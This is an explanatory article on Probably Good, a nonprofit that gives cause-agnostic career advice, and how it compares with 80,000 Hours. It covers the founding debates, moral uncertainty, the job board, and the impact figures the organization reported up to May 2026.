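# Probably Good as a broader alternative to 80,000 Hours in career advice

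## The gap in career advice that Probably Good was founded to fill

Probably Good is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced it on 6 November 2020. They meant it to complement 80,000 Hours, an older and better-known organization named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Both come out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

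Effective altruists group the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Career advice depends heavily on cause prioritization, which means judging which of these areas deserve more effort. An adviser who thinks some causes matter far more than others will try to steer people toward those causes, while one who is less confident in any ranking has more reason to start from the cause a person already cares about.

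By 2020, 80,000 Hours was steering people toward careers working on problems such as AI, biological risks and nuclear security. Its staff leaned toward longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The careers they most recommended, which they called priority paths, included AI policy and working at an effective altruist organization. None of the priority paths were in global health or in ending factory farming.

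### A broad service or a narrow one

80,000 Hours had started out broader than this, and some of the older material stayed on its website while the staff narrowed their focus. In late 2018, a user called lexande criticized the result on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *Towards Better EA Career Advice* (2018), lexande argued that 80,000 Hours was vague about what it takes to get a job in a given field and offered almost nothing concrete on backup plans, though most people who aim at very competitive careers will end up needing one. Its advice was also inconsistent, because it recommended broad, flexible skills in its career guide but narrow skills suited to the problems that looked most important at the time in its 2017 annual report. Many of lexande's friends came away from the 80,000 Hours website demoralized.

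80,000 Hours replied at length within weeks. (A commenter thanked "Ben" for a related answer in the same thread, so the writer was probably Benjamin Todd, who led 80,000 Hours for ten years.) The organization acknowledged the inconsistency, apologized, and attributed the whole complaint to two different visions of what it could be. One was a broad service that would help a large share of graduates with ordinary matters like finding a job and working out what they are good at, whether or not they suited the most urgent roles. The other was a narrow service for filling the worst skill shortages in the most pressing problems, which would probably help fewer people.

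80,000 Hours chose to serve a narrow audience and gave several reasons. The problems it ranked highest seemed to lack a small number of people with particular expertise, so placing a few people well could make a big difference. A few large career changes are also easier to bring about and track than many small ones. A small team couldn't serve both a narrow and a broad audience well, because whatever improved the site for one made it worse for the other. Some strong candidates for the priority paths had already said that they found the advice too simplistic and stopped reading.

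Another argument for the narrow service was that nobody else offered it, while general career advice was plentiful. Lexande didn't accept this, writing that most existing career advice is terrible because it is out of date, generalizes from people who happened to succeed, and comes from people with little stake in whether the reader does well. 80,000 Hours agreed that such advice was usually quite bad and said this had been one of the motives for starting the organization. That concession considerably weakens the argument that the narrow service was more neglected, but it doesn't affect the argument about limited staff.

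The way 80,000 Hours measured its own success also favored moves into its priority paths. In notes to its 2018 annual review, it said it counted a "plan change" when someone reported changing career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated each change at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points by how much difference it made compared with what would have happened otherwise. A typical 100 was someone moving into a promising position in a priority path, while a typical 1 was someone pledging to give away part of their income. Ten changes rated 10 were supposed to be worth about as much as a single 100, and by the end of 2018 the staff had recorded only about twenty 100s.

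A reader of the forum thread asked how this system would score a software engineer who earned $200,000 a year and began donating $60,000 of it. The answer was roughly 10 points, enough for the top 150 changes of all time, provided that 80,000 Hours was mainly responsible and the money went to a fund for the long-term future or something equivalent. A commenter then roughly estimated, from survey figures that 80,000 Hours had pointed to, that the same donation to global health or animal welfare would score about 1. If that is right, a team working to raise its score had little reason to spend time on people who favored those causes.

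It is unclear how many readers the narrow focus put off, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its notes to the annual review that it had little data on the question. Commenters on lexande's post described talented friends who had tried for the recommended jobs and failed, and one thought the advice suited only the "top half of Oxford". 80,000 Hours replied that government jobs, which were among its top recommendations, were open to a much wider group, and that other readers had found the site motivating.

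A career could also be missing from the site because 80,000 Hours had not examined it. Arden Koehler (2019), in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*, written a few months before she was due to join the staff, explained that the organization's knowledge grew outward from the effective altruism community. It rarely missed jobs at organizations the community already knew, but it often missed good jobs elsewhere or had no time to look into them. A reader who couldn't find a career on the site therefore had no easy way to tell whether 80,000 Hours had judged it weak or had never examined it.

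One reader asked whether 80,000 Hours might set up a sister organization for the broader audience. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered this and decided against it. It would lose a key manager to work it expected to do less good, its donors would probably be less keen on the project, and it wasn't clear how to tell people which of the two organizations to use. It added that a new team might be better placed to try.

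### What 80,000 Hours said it would not provide

In April 2020, 80,000 Hours published a statement of what it would and would not offer, so that other groups could see the gaps. More than half of its effort would go to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might be able to enter a priority path. About 30% would go to other work on its priority problems or on problems that might become priorities. The remaining 20% would cover all other roles and problems.

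"Might be able to enter" meant roughly that a person had at least a 5% chance of success in one or more of the paths, supposing that path was their best option. This test is fairly generous, but someone who only just passes it has a 95% chance of failing, so lexande's point about backup plans applied even to people in the target audience.

One-on-one advice was the scarcest service. Each person took three to four hours of staff time, and 80,000 Hours expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year. It could speak to only about 20% of applicants, and nearly all of them had to pass the 5% test. Other services had a little more room for a wider range of problems, which would get about a fifth of podcast episodes and a fifth of the time spent on the job board. The board listed a significant number of jobs in global health and factory farming, but the staff planned no new detailed articles on either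 subject.

The statement then listed the larger groups that needed someone else's help:

- people drawn to causes with nearer-term effects, such as global health and factory farming
- people who wanted material in a language other than English, or advice specific to non-English-speaking countries
- people over 35, and especially over 40
- people under 20, and especially under 18
- people who wanted to donate well or do some part-time advocacy without significantly changing career
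- people who could make a valuable career change, but not into a priority path or anything close to one

These gaps mattered more than they would have for an ordinary specialist service. According to a then-unpublished survey of the movement, 80,000 Hours had become the most common way to discover and get involved in effective altruism. Newcomers with all sorts of interests were therefore arriving at a site its staff had designed mainly for a few of them.

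A former community organizer commented on the forum's copy of the statement that it disappointed him. He thought advisers could hold firm views about causes and still give impartial help, much as civil servants with political opinions advise ministers of any party. Todd replied for 80,000 Hours that broadening its advice would move effort to areas where the staff expected far less impact, and that this was probably the main consideration. He also thought it would be hard to do honestly. If 80,000 Hours didn't rank causes, it would lose one of the most informative parts of its advice, and if it promoted causes its staff didn't rate highly, it would mislead readers about its values. It also had only about 14 staff to cover six priority areas.

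Todd preferred that people who prioritize a cause, such as global poverty or animal welfare, give the career advice on it. Some of this work was already under way. A few days after Todd's statement appeared, Vaidehi Agarwalla (2020) asked other forum users what they were working on in *What career advice gaps are you trying to fill?* Animal Advocacy Careers, a new nonprofit, was preparing coaching and skills profiles for people who wanted to help animals. Agarwalla's own Local Career Advice Network supported organizers of local groups, who often advised people who were too old for 80,000 Hours' target audience, lived outside the US and UK, or were interested in other causes. There was still no general service for individuals who had not settled on a cause.

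### The Nevo brothers' plan

Omer and Sella Nevo had been giving career advice for several years before this. They described the work only as local, but it was presumably in Israel, since both were founders of Effective Altruism Israel. Neither was a careers adviser by profession. Omer had co-founded the startup Neowize and was a vice president at the company that bought it. Sella ran Google's flood forecasting project and taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University.

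The brothers had felt for a while that there was room for a more general careers organization. After reading the April statement, they asked 80,000 Hours how a new group could fill some of the gaps, then spent a few months planning, writing and interviewing experts. When they announced Probably Good that November, the people they thanked for advice included Michelle Hutchinson, who worked on advising at 80,000 Hours. They presented the two organizations as complementary. Probably Good would help people according to their own values and circumstances, stay agnostic about disputed questions as a matter of principle, and refer people to 80,000 Hours or Animal Advocacy Careers when either suited them better.

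Todd had preferred a set of specialists, each committed to a cause, but the Nevos proposed a single generalist. They gave two reasons for starting broad. Offering some help in many areas would show them where demand was unmet, so they could specialize later with better information. Alternatively, Probably Good could make breadth its specialty and act as a "router", helping people through their first decisions and then connecting them with experts or organizations in their chosen field. A router would also partly solve the problem that had put 80,000 Hours off a sister organization, which was how people would know which service to use.

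Probably Good described its first projects in a separate planning document. It had begun writing an introductory career guide for newcomers who might not share all of the movement's values, and planned guides for people in particular situations, such as those hoping to change a large corporation from within.

It also wanted to renew the career profiles that 80,000 Hours had stopped updating. The brothers had noticed that people still looked for and appreciated these pages, even those marked as out of date, and they worried that readers were relying on old information because they had nothing better. However, 80,000 Hours had said in the 2018 thread that its profiles of less competitive careers, such as web design and allied health, took a long time to write, attracted little attention and, as far as it knew, changed nobody's plans. Neither side gave readership figures, so it was unclear whether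 renewed profiles would attract readers.

The third plan was small-scale one-on-one advice. Demand was clear, since 80,000 Hours had turned away hundreds of requests the year before and had a waiting list several months long without promoting the service. The Nevos already had the experience and systems to begin, and they needed the conversations to learn whether their advice was useful. They also expected that good advice to "extremely talented top candidates" could have an unusually large effect. Here they were closer to 80,000 Hours than to lexande. Their plan considerably widened the range of causes, but it did less for people whose main problem was that every recommended job was too hard to get.

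The brothers hoped to start publishing material online within a month or two of the announcement. The EA Forum's *Career advising* page lists a post by Sella Nevo introducing a new beta version of the website on 27 October 2021, almost a year later. It also lists a June 2022 post in which Hutchinson wrote that 80,000 Hours would still be happy to see more careers projects.

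## How Probably Good advises when it is unsure which cause matters most

In their 2020 announcement, the Nevo brothers set out three principles for Probably Good:

- Optimizing for impact: the organization should try to do as much good as possible, both in how it runs itself and in the careers it recommends, and should never be content with "just doing good".
- Agnosticism: people who all want to do the most good still disagree about morality and about how to weigh evidence. When an open question affects a recommendation, which the brothers said happens often, Probably Good tries to show which assumptions make a career look promising.
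- Experimental approach: the brothers didn't know how well the project would go, so they promised to measure its effects openly, criticize their own strategies and change course if necessary.

Probably Good does not stay agnostic on questions with well-established empirical evidence, or where the relevant professionals or academics have reached a consensus. An adviser following this rule could leave open how much future generations matter, but not whether vaccines prevent measles.

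Many of the disputes that divide effective altruists are among these open questions. The brothers gave the example of a disagreement about evidence, in which some people favor programs with measurable results and distrust speculative work that is hard to check. Others back uncertain projects because they estimate that the expected benefit is orders of magnitude larger. This disagreement largely explains why some choose global health and others choose preventing human extinction, and more data on either cause is unlikely to settle it soon.

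Sella Nevo told a commenter that the brothers would consider a cause if a non-negligible share of effective altruists found it promising, which could include psychedelics, anti-aging research and macroeconomic policy. He called this a reasonable proxy and expected it to change. It is a fairly weak proxy, because effective altruists are a self-selected group who share many assumptions. The brothers listed how to define "a consistent agnostic worldview" as one of their most critical open questions.

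### From the principle to the advice

Another commenter asked whether Probably Good would simply help someone who said they wanted to work on global health, or would first check that the person knew why some people don't prioritize it.

Probably Good's recommended career-planning process would ask readers to think about which causes to prioritize, including whether people in distant countries, animals and future generations deserve moral concern. Readers could skip that process. Someone who went straight to a profile of development economics would mostly read about development economics. The profile would also note that the career is promising mainly from a near-term perspective and link to the arguments. In one-on-one advice, the brothers would suggest the same reading but were willing to answer narrower questions. They expected more applicants than they could see and said they might favor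 people who were "pursuing all avenues to increasing their impact", so someone with a fixed cause might have a harder time getting a call.

In May 2023, a reader asked how Probably Good differed from 80,000 Hours. Omer Nevo, replying for Probably Good, said the biggest difference in approach was that Probably Good was "a lot more uncertain about things". He said this affected its recommendations, conversations with advisees and the careers it was open to. Another reader asked him to be more specific.

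In a 2024 reply under its post introducing condensed articles from its career guide, Probably Good wrote that it gives relatively more weight than 80,000 Hours to uncertainty about morals and evidence, and to worldview diversification. It therefore concentrates on information and tools for making decisions "rather than final conclusions". It still tends to refer committed longtermists to 80,000 Hours.

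Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right and taking that into account when deciding. One response is worldview diversification, which means spreading effort across causes favored by different plausible views. Most people can't do much of this because they have only one career at a time, but an adviser can do it by helping different people into different fields. In its founding document on impact, Probably Good listed global health, animal welfare, climate change, mental health and scientific research among the causes that needed more career advice, and argued that, given moral uncertainty, it was plausibly "incredibly important to support work in all of them".

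The brothers also had a practical reason to prefer tools. A method for comparing jobs is useful even in a country where the adviser knows no employers. A commenter who had helped about 30 people plan their careers warned that a team covering every cause worldwide might give bad advice, because high-impact careers are hard to evaluate and change often. The brothers replied that they required interviews with at least seven experts for advice marked high confidence and at least three for advice marked low confidence. They also wanted to teach readers how to look for opportunities in their own country or with their own skills.

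The drawback of offering tools is that readers must make the hardest judgment themselves, though they have usually thought about it less than the adviser has. Someone who comes to a careers site because they can't decide between causes may want to know what the staff think.

Probably Good's later publications are broad, but choosing which causes to cover is still a judgment about what matters. By May 2023 it had completed its career guide and done a lot of work on global health. *From biosecurity to mental health* (2025) announced overviews of biosecurity, mental health, economic growth and AI safety, and described them as a look at "various impactful career paths worth considering". This description does not rank them. The job board makes a further judgment by highlighting the roles whose expected impact Probably Good is more confident about.

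In *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*, 80,000 Hours asks readers to make their own list of problems. It also accepts that someone may do better in an area they consider less pressing if they find an unusually good opportunity there or are an unusually good fit. Unlike Probably Good, however, it thinks that reflecting on which problem to work on, and switching if necessary, is probably the most valuable part of career planning.

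### The dispute over the name

The brothers chose the name Probably Good partly to be open about their uncertainty. They also liked that "good" could refer to both the quality of the advice and its moral impact, since they were unsure about both.

Several forum users disliked the name "Probably Good". One, Michael, thought it suggested a lack of ambition and worried that it sounded like a joke, the sort of name the Weasley brothers in *Harry Potter* would come up with. Another user said they would be embarrassed to refer people to an organization with that name. They had also misread the post's original title, "A New Career Guidance Organization: Probably Good", as a judgment on whether such an organization should exist. The brothers who wrote the post changed its title.

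Other readers defended the name. One thought it suited an organization that wanted to increase many people's impact moderately, whereas 80,000 Hours wanted to increase a few people's impact a lot. Another pointed out that Carlsberg had done well by calling itself "probably the best beer in the world".

Omer Nevo, replying for Probably Good, agreed that the name might suggest low quality or effort to some people. He worried more that people would expect too much certainty and follow advice without enough thought. He argued that an organization has other ways to show that its work is good, but very few ways to make people less sure of its advice. 80,000 Hours had repeatedly stressed its uncertainty without getting the effect it wanted. In his own advising calls, Nevo set expectations in the first few minutes because he had found them very hard to correct half an hour in.

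Michael thought this might be the best argument for the name, but he questioned why a name would work when repeated warnings hadn't worked for 80,000 Hours. Omer accepted that the name probably wouldn't have a very large effect by itself, and said his own experience was far from strong evidence. The brothers had tried the name on quite a few people, including some unfamiliar with effective altruism, and it had done much better than the alternatives. They said they would change it if the feedback stayed bad, but Probably Good was still using it in May 2026.

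### A worked example

Suppose someone is choosing between two careers and is unsure which of two moral views is right. The calculation here uses invented numbers and only illustrates moral uncertainty; it is not a method that Probably Good prescribes.

| | Value if view X is right | Value if view Y is right |
|---|---|---|
| Career A | 100 | 5 |
| Career B | 10 | 40 |

Let p be the probability the person assigns to X being right, and suppose Y is the only alternative. The expected value of A is 100p + 5(1 − p), and the expected value of B is 10p + 40(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 28%, and A is better when p is higher. Someone who thinks X is 40% likely to be right should therefore choose A, which has an expected value of 43 compared with 28 for B, even though they think X is probably wrong.

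Now suppose this person would be bad enough at A to halve its value under both views. A's expected value falls to 21.5, so B is better, and the threshold rises from 28% to about 48%. Personal fit, meaning how well someone is likely to do in a given job, can change which option is better even if their moral views stay the same.

All of this assumes that value can be compared across moral views. A score of 100 under X and 40 under Y must be in the same units, and there is no agreed way to ensure this. Multiplying every score under Y by ten would raise the original threshold from 28% to about 80%, without changing how the two careers rank under either view. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* gives a real example of the difficulty, which is comparing a small probability of vast suffering with a larger probability of moderate flourishing. It proposes putting much less weight on a cause's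 estimated importance when choosing a career, and hedging through worldview diversification.

*We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* similarly argues that people should be humble about claims that one cause beats another, because even those who are confident in a set of moral theories face unsettled questions about how to combine them. The post also treats this uncertainty as a reason to diversify, whereas calculating expected values would send everyone with the same estimates and the same fit into the same career.

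### What it could cost not to steer people

The main objection to agnosticism about causes is that it could lead people to do much less good. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver of your impact* argues that some problems are far bigger and more neglected than others, so the choice of problem probably matters more than anything else about a career. *Taking prioritisation within EA seriously* adds that the factors behind a career's impact multiply together. If they do, an excellent organization and a clever approach can't make up for a much less important cause.

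The choice of cause could matter a great deal. If 100 people would each do one unit of good in their preferred cause but 100 units in another, persuading just one of them to switch would raise the group's total from 100 to 199. An adviser who left everyone in their preferred cause would have to nearly double the impact of all 100 people to achieve the same thing.

Moral uncertainty does little to weaken this objection if the stakes are large enough. If A's value under view X in the worked example is raised from 100 to 10,000, A becomes the better choice for anyone whose credence in X is above about 0.35%, and halving A's value for poor fit raises that threshold only to about 0.75%. Someone who accepts 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* and thinks that the coming years could decide humanity's future is in roughly this position. The argument then depends on whether to trust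 such large estimates, which is the disagreement about evidence that the Nevos had cited as a reason for agnosticism.

The brothers also replied that many people won't or can't switch causes. Their education, experience and skills may tie them to a field as firmly as their values do, and in some cases switching to a completely different cause wouldn't be desirable. Advice on doing more good within their field could help them more than advice to leave it, which would probably achieve nothing.

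This answer works well for a doctor committed to global health, but less well for a student who hasn't chosen a cause and would take a recommendation seriously. Probably Good said it would strongly recommend relevant reading to anyone who wanted help choosing. Whether that is enough depends on how good the reader's judgment is and how confident the adviser can justifiably be.

### A step on the way to priority paths

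The founding impact document gave another reason for being broad, which fits less well with agnosticism about causes. Under the heading "A step on the way to priority paths", Probably Good argued that some people might suit the top priority paths, but not immediately. Some might not yet accept cause neutrality, which means choosing a cause by how much good they could do there rather than by attachment to it. The document gave the example of someone attached to climate change. Others might not yet be willing to make a large sacrifice, such as moving to another country. Starting with an easier change could give them time to consider "even higher impact changes".

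The founders' evidence was that most local effective altruism groups were open and agnostic, and that these groups also did the most direct outreach. They called this "at least suggestive" that a foot-in-the-door approach works. The evidence is weak, because local groups might do most of the outreach simply by being local. In the announcement thread, the brothers also said that in their own advising, answering the questions people already cared about, while raising considerations they might have missed, had been a great way to introduce them to the idea of maximizing impact.

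The brothers hoped that even someone who cared only about the top priority paths would find that Probably Good increased the number of people pursuing them. An agnostic adviser can say this without endorsing the ranking. But the impact document also describes people as not "ready yet" to accept some of effective altruism's ideas, which implies that they should eventually do so. A reader who picks climate change after careful thought would be a success by the standard of agnosticism, but this passage implies that they might still move on to something better.

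The two aims are compatible if Probably Good is open about its hopes and gives equally good advice to people who never move on. The founders partly met the first condition by publishing the document, but someone who found the career guide through a search engine had no particular reason to read that document.

A commenter had the opposite worry, that Probably Good might bring in many newcomers who never became neutral between causes, and so erode what was distinctive about the effective altruism community. Omer Nevo replied that the organization would be about as broad as the rest of the movement, wouldn't accept conclusions that people had reached "in shoddy ways", and would stay small until it had assessed the risks. He also said that he and Sella were still discussing what "Agnostic EA" meant.

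The brothers intended to test the step-by-step hope by comparing the careers of people who discovered 80,000 Hours through Probably Good with those of people who discovered it elsewhere. As a stronger test, a commenter suggested randomly assigning applicants who would suit either organization to a call with one of them, then seeing what they went on to do. Someone else offered to help but expected that many people would use both services anyway, and that differences between individuals would make the necessary sample very large. The two organizations also hoped for different outcomes, so a single measure of success might not suit both.

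## Whom Probably Good reaches, and with what results

Probably Good now publishes career guides and a newsletter, runs a job board and gives one-on-one advice. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, has made it four grants totaling just over $3 million. Most of that came from *Probably Good general support 2024*, a grant of $2 million over two years. The Nevo brothers then moved from running the organization to a new board and, after a long search, chose Itamar, the former head of growth, as executive director.

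### Causes and professions

Probably Good comes closest to its aim of breadth in the range of causes it covers. It has 2025 overviews of causes such as AI safety and biosecurity, a section on climate change, and an overview of farmed animal welfare added in February 2026. In May 2026 it added an article on less familiar problems that advanced AI might bring, such as groups using AI to entrench their power and the possibility that AI systems are sentient.

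These overviews are mostly for newcomers. In *Probably Good's Quick takes*, Probably Good (2026) described the one on farmed animals as an approachable introduction and warned that it would hold few surprises for people who already knew the subject. That overview should therefore help someone choosing between causes more than someone who has already chosen. Probably Good's advisers may refer people who have already chosen to a specialist organization.

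Some of Probably Good's work reaches people who have already settled on a cause. Its workshop with BlueDot Impact, *How to (actually) get a job that makes a difference*, covered résumés, networking and handling rejection. BlueDot trains people to work on AI safety, so many attendees had presumably chosen their field and wanted help getting into it.

Probably Good also covers a wide range of professions. Since 2022, it has announced profiles of medicine (written with High Impact Medicine, which advises doctors), monitoring and evaluation, communications, operations and policy. People can do most of these jobs in almost any cause area. *Probably Good's new guide to operations careers* (2025) covers the widely varying work of operations staff, how to judge whether it would suit you, and how to get relevant experience first.

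Probably Good also writes about getting hired, a subject on which lexande had found 80,000 Hours too vague. In February 2026, for example, it told readers not to rule themselves out of "entry-level" jobs that ask for experience, because employers often treat their requirements as a wish list. It suggested internships, volunteering and independent projects as ways to show the same skills. One reader replied that employers had become more selective, particularly in tech, where junior engineers were competing with laid-off senior ones. The post had cited no data on how often people get hired without meeting every requirement, and the reader asked for some.

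### Countries, languages and ages

There is less evidence that Probably Good serves people in many countries, though it has tried to. In 2022, *We're hiring* advertised a role that would help local groups give advice suited to their own context. A year later, Probably Good introduced a page of other organizations' job boards, some specific to a region, in *Probably Good published a list of impact-focused job boards*. It didn't endorse every job on those boards and told readers to assess the openings themselves.

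Probably Good's job board is meant to include regions that effective altruists have neglected, and users can filter it by location. However, the organization's announcements don't break the roles down by country, so it is hard to know how useful the board would be to someone in, say, Nairobi or Lima.

Probably Good also seems to leave out people who want advice in a language other than English, one of the groups 80,000 Hours had said it would not serve. Probably Good announced dozens of guides, events and services on the EA Forum between July 2022 and January 2026, and none of the titles mentions a translation or a service in another language. It may have done some of this work without announcing it there.

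Probably Good and its funder, Coefficient Giving, differ slightly on which career stages the organization serves. In *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025), Probably Good invited applications from people at any career stage. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) describes the organization as "catering mainly to students and early-career professionals" and directs mid-career readers to another grantee, High Impact Professionals.

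Both could be right if older people are welcome but seldom apply. Some of the written advice is certainly for them. A January 2026 post explained that employers who reject people as overqualified may worry that a former manager lacks recent hands-on experience, will get bored or will want more money. It advised applicants to address these worries in the cover letter.

### The job board

Probably Good launched its job board in May 2024. *We’re scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* reports more than 800 roles in October 2025, about three times the original figure. The board passed 1,200 roles in January 2026 and 1,600 in May. It quickly outgrew its original systems, and Probably Good (2026), in *Launching a massively improved version of our job board*, announced an overhaul with a better interface and email alerts.

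Probably Good highlights about 20% of the roles on its job board, the ones it is more confident about. If that share held when the board had 1,600 roles, roughly 320 were highlighted. The staff seem to make this judgment mainly about employers, since they have also called the feature a "highlighted orgs filter". If so, readers may learn little from a highlight about how much one job at an organization matters compared with another.

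The other 80% have caused some doubt. *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026) describes a competing board run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement. CEA copied most of Probably Good's highlighted full-time roles but left out the rest, because Probably Good "has a broader definition of impactful roles than we do". Jian Xin Lim, who organizes the effective altruism group in Cambridge, then struggled to see why anyone would need Probably Good's board unless they wanted jobs that were "less likely to be impactful by EA lights".

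Probably Good replied that many impactful roles fall outside the highlighted group, and that many people would be right to consider roles both inside and outside it. It mentioned personal fit, "absorbency" (presumably how many more people a field can take on) and counterfactual impact (the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it).

Some invented numbers show how the last of these could matter. Suppose a highlighted job would do 100 units of good if the second-best applicant took it, and you would do it 2% better. Taking it adds 2 units. A less prominent job might do only 20 units in the hands of the second-best applicant, but if you would do it 25% better, taking it adds 5. (This ignores whatever you and the other applicants would do instead.)

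The argument is sound, but it only supports listing jobs that do a reasonable amount of good to begin with. If the second job did 2 units of good instead of 20, being 25% better at it would add only half a unit. Applicants also need some idea of how they compare with the competition, and they can't get that from a listing.

So a lot depends on how carefully the staff choose the roles. Probably Good's *Job Board Support Contractor*, a job advertisement, describes the routine work of going through listings that software has collected, deciding which meet the organization's criteria and filling in missing details. Staff at 80,000 Hours normally spend less than a minute on a role if they know the employer and that type of job, but they often take longer over unfamiliar ones. Staff who deliberately look for overlooked employers will have more unfamiliar roles to assess, so they must either spend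 more time on each role or accept more mistakes.

### The results Probably Good reported in May 2026

On 5 May 2026, Probably Good (2026), in *We grew ~10x last year*, published highlights from an internal assessment. It said that over roughly the previous year and a half it had:

- helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers
- helped more than 190 people change their career plans
- helped more than 380 people take over 1,100 smaller steps, such as volunteering, donating, attending events or learning skills
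- given more than 500 advising calls
- reached more than 150,000 clicks a year on roles on its job board.

The staff chose to publish this short version instead of waiting until they had time for a longer one.

Probably Good described the 85 career moves as 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period, so the earlier total was about five. A large multiple is easier to achieve from such a low base, but the increase is still real, and the current period had a few months left.

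The multiples also depend on where the comparison starts. Probably Good said clicks on its job board had grown 38-fold, which implies about 4,000 a year in the earlier period. A month before, it had said that clicks grew more than fivefold in twelve months, to well over 100,000, which implies around 20,000 in the previous twelve months. Both can be true if the board existed for only a small part of the earlier evaluation period. The newsletter also started small, growing 29-fold from about 450 subscribers to more than 13,000.

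A bigger audience doesn't always mean more impact, as 80,000 Hours found. 80,000 Hours (2025) said it had spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships from 2023 to mid-2025. The results generally met or beat expectations, but an analysis in 2025 then suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as hoped, and 80,000 Hours cut this spending. Probably Good plans to use paid promotion to grow its newsletter, so it could run into the same problem.

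Probably Good changed its one-on-one advice more than any other service. It stopped its previous program, restarted almost from scratch in April 2025 and hired two advisers. By November, it had roughly doubled its capacity. One user, Daniel Barham, called the advice "uniquely thorough and tailored" and said the adviser had made a real effort to understand his values.

Probably Good paused its workshops and headhunting, which its advisers had been running very part-time, to concentrate on advising. The 18 workshops had drawn more than 380 participants, and the headhunting had produced more than 240 referrals for 11 roles. Probably Good didn't report how many referrals led to hires.

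The number of placements may well be very small. 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knew of only 24 placements in which the searches had made some difference. At that rate, 11 searches would lead to about half a placement. This rate may not apply to Probably Good, because 80,000 Hours was supplying lists of candidates, mostly for AI safety and related work. Still, the pause probably prevented few successes in the short run.

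### How far to trust the 85 career moves

In a comment on the May post, SiobhanBall asked how Probably Good separated the changes it had caused from those that would have happened anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they would have been to make the change without its services, and also looks at any notes they share and which services they used. It described these methods as "very much a work in progress".

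These are sensible questions, but people are not very good at knowing what they would otherwise have done. Someone who has just landed a job they love may give a helpful adviser too much credit, or forget that a friend suggested the same field a year earlier. People who had a good experience are probably also more likely to get in touch. Probably Good encourages them to, and has told job-board users that a quick message makes a huge difference in helping it and its funders know that the service works.

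The true number of moves could also be higher than 85, because many people who find a job through a website never tell the people who run it. It isn't clear whether 85 counts everyone who moved after getting help, or whether Probably Good has already removed the people who would have moved anyway. If it counts everyone and a third would have moved anyway, Probably Good caused about 57 of the moves.

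Probably Good also didn't define "impactful career" in the post. The term could mean a job at a highlighted organization or any of the 1,600 roles on the board, and the result is much more impressive if it means the former.

80,000 Hours was more explicit in its early years. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined a significant plan change as a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly attributable to the organization, and counted 107 of them by December 2013. It isn't obvious how to measure 20% of a career plan, and "plausibly attributable" is a lenient test, but readers could see the rule and disagree with it.

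The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply for career advice are often about to change jobs, so many would move without it. Following similar applicants who didn't get a call would show how many, but not how much good the moves did, because an employer who hires someone Probably Good advised might otherwise have hired a candidate who was nearly as good.

Employers occasionally provide some evidence. In the same thread, Aidan Alexander said that the first person hired by FarmKind, which raises money for farmed animal charities, had heard of FarmKind through Probably Good. He thanked Probably Good and called the new colleague excellent. His comment confirms that Probably Good made the introduction and that the hire went well, but it doesn't show who else FarmKind could have hired.

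### Miri Muntean's career change

The most detailed account of someone Probably Good helped comes from Coefficient Giving. Miri Muntean was an implementation consultant in her mid-twenties who thought she would eventually like to be an entrepreneur. In late 2021 she found Probably Good's guide to nonprofit entrepreneurship and read the material it linked to over the following months. She says Probably Good helped her decide to apply to the Charity Entrepreneurship program, in which the nonprofit Ambitious Impact trains people to start charities.

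Muntean finished the program in 2024 and used its seed grant to co-found the Access to Medicines Initiative, which works to keep public health facilities supplied with contraceptives. The initiative has since helped the Nigerian state of Katsina pass a policy that allows domestic funding for contraceptives. Coefficient Giving expects the initiative to protect more than 60,000 couples and save over 100 lives in a year as it expands to another 750 facilities.

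The case is good evidence that a written guide can change what someone thinks is possible. Muntean had "kind of resigned" herself to earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and had thought of entrepreneurship as something for later. She also described the guide as unbiased, which is how the Nevos had wanted readers to see their advice.

Muntean's account doesn't show how much of the outcome was due to Probably Good. She had already tried starting a for-profit business, so she might have found the program another way. Ambitious Impact selected, trained and funded her, and might have given her place to another capable founder if she hadn't applied. The number of lives saved is also a projection for work that was still expanding.

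One success also doesn't show what usually happens. Coefficient Giving, which funds both Probably Good and Ambitious Impact, chose the story to illustrate the value of its grants. The same article profiles three people helped by other career organizations, two of whom also founded charities through Ambitious Impact's program. If the career organization and Ambitious Impact each counted the full benefit of a new charity, the funder would count it twice.

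Coefficient Giving acknowledges that career advice is harder to evaluate than its other grants, and that the effects of a career change can take years to become clear. Muntean took more than two years to go from reading the guide to founding a charity. That process began well before the 2024 grant and the new advising program, so it is evidence for Probably Good's early writing but provides little evidence about the services behind the May 2026 figures.

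### Comparison with 80,000 Hours' latest evaluation

80,000 Hours published its last in-depth review in September 2025 and has since switched to short updates every six months. The latest in its *Organisational reviews* covers the second half of 2025. Even the in-depth review was a "minimal version", and staff warned that its brevity had made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. Probably Good's list of highlights likely has a similar positive slant.

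For its latest report, *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations about its job board. It reports learning of roughly 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. At the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came through the board. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, as in 2024, though they were getting more weak candidates from the board than before.

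| | Probably Good | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on job listings | more than 150,000 a year, as of May 2026 | 961,519 in 2024 |
| Advising calls | more than 500 since restarting the program | 1,317 in 2024 |
| Reported career outcomes | more than 85 moves into impactful careers, through all services | about 181 newly discovered placements, through the job board alone |
| Main evidence for those outcomes | apparently users' own accounts | a survey of employers |

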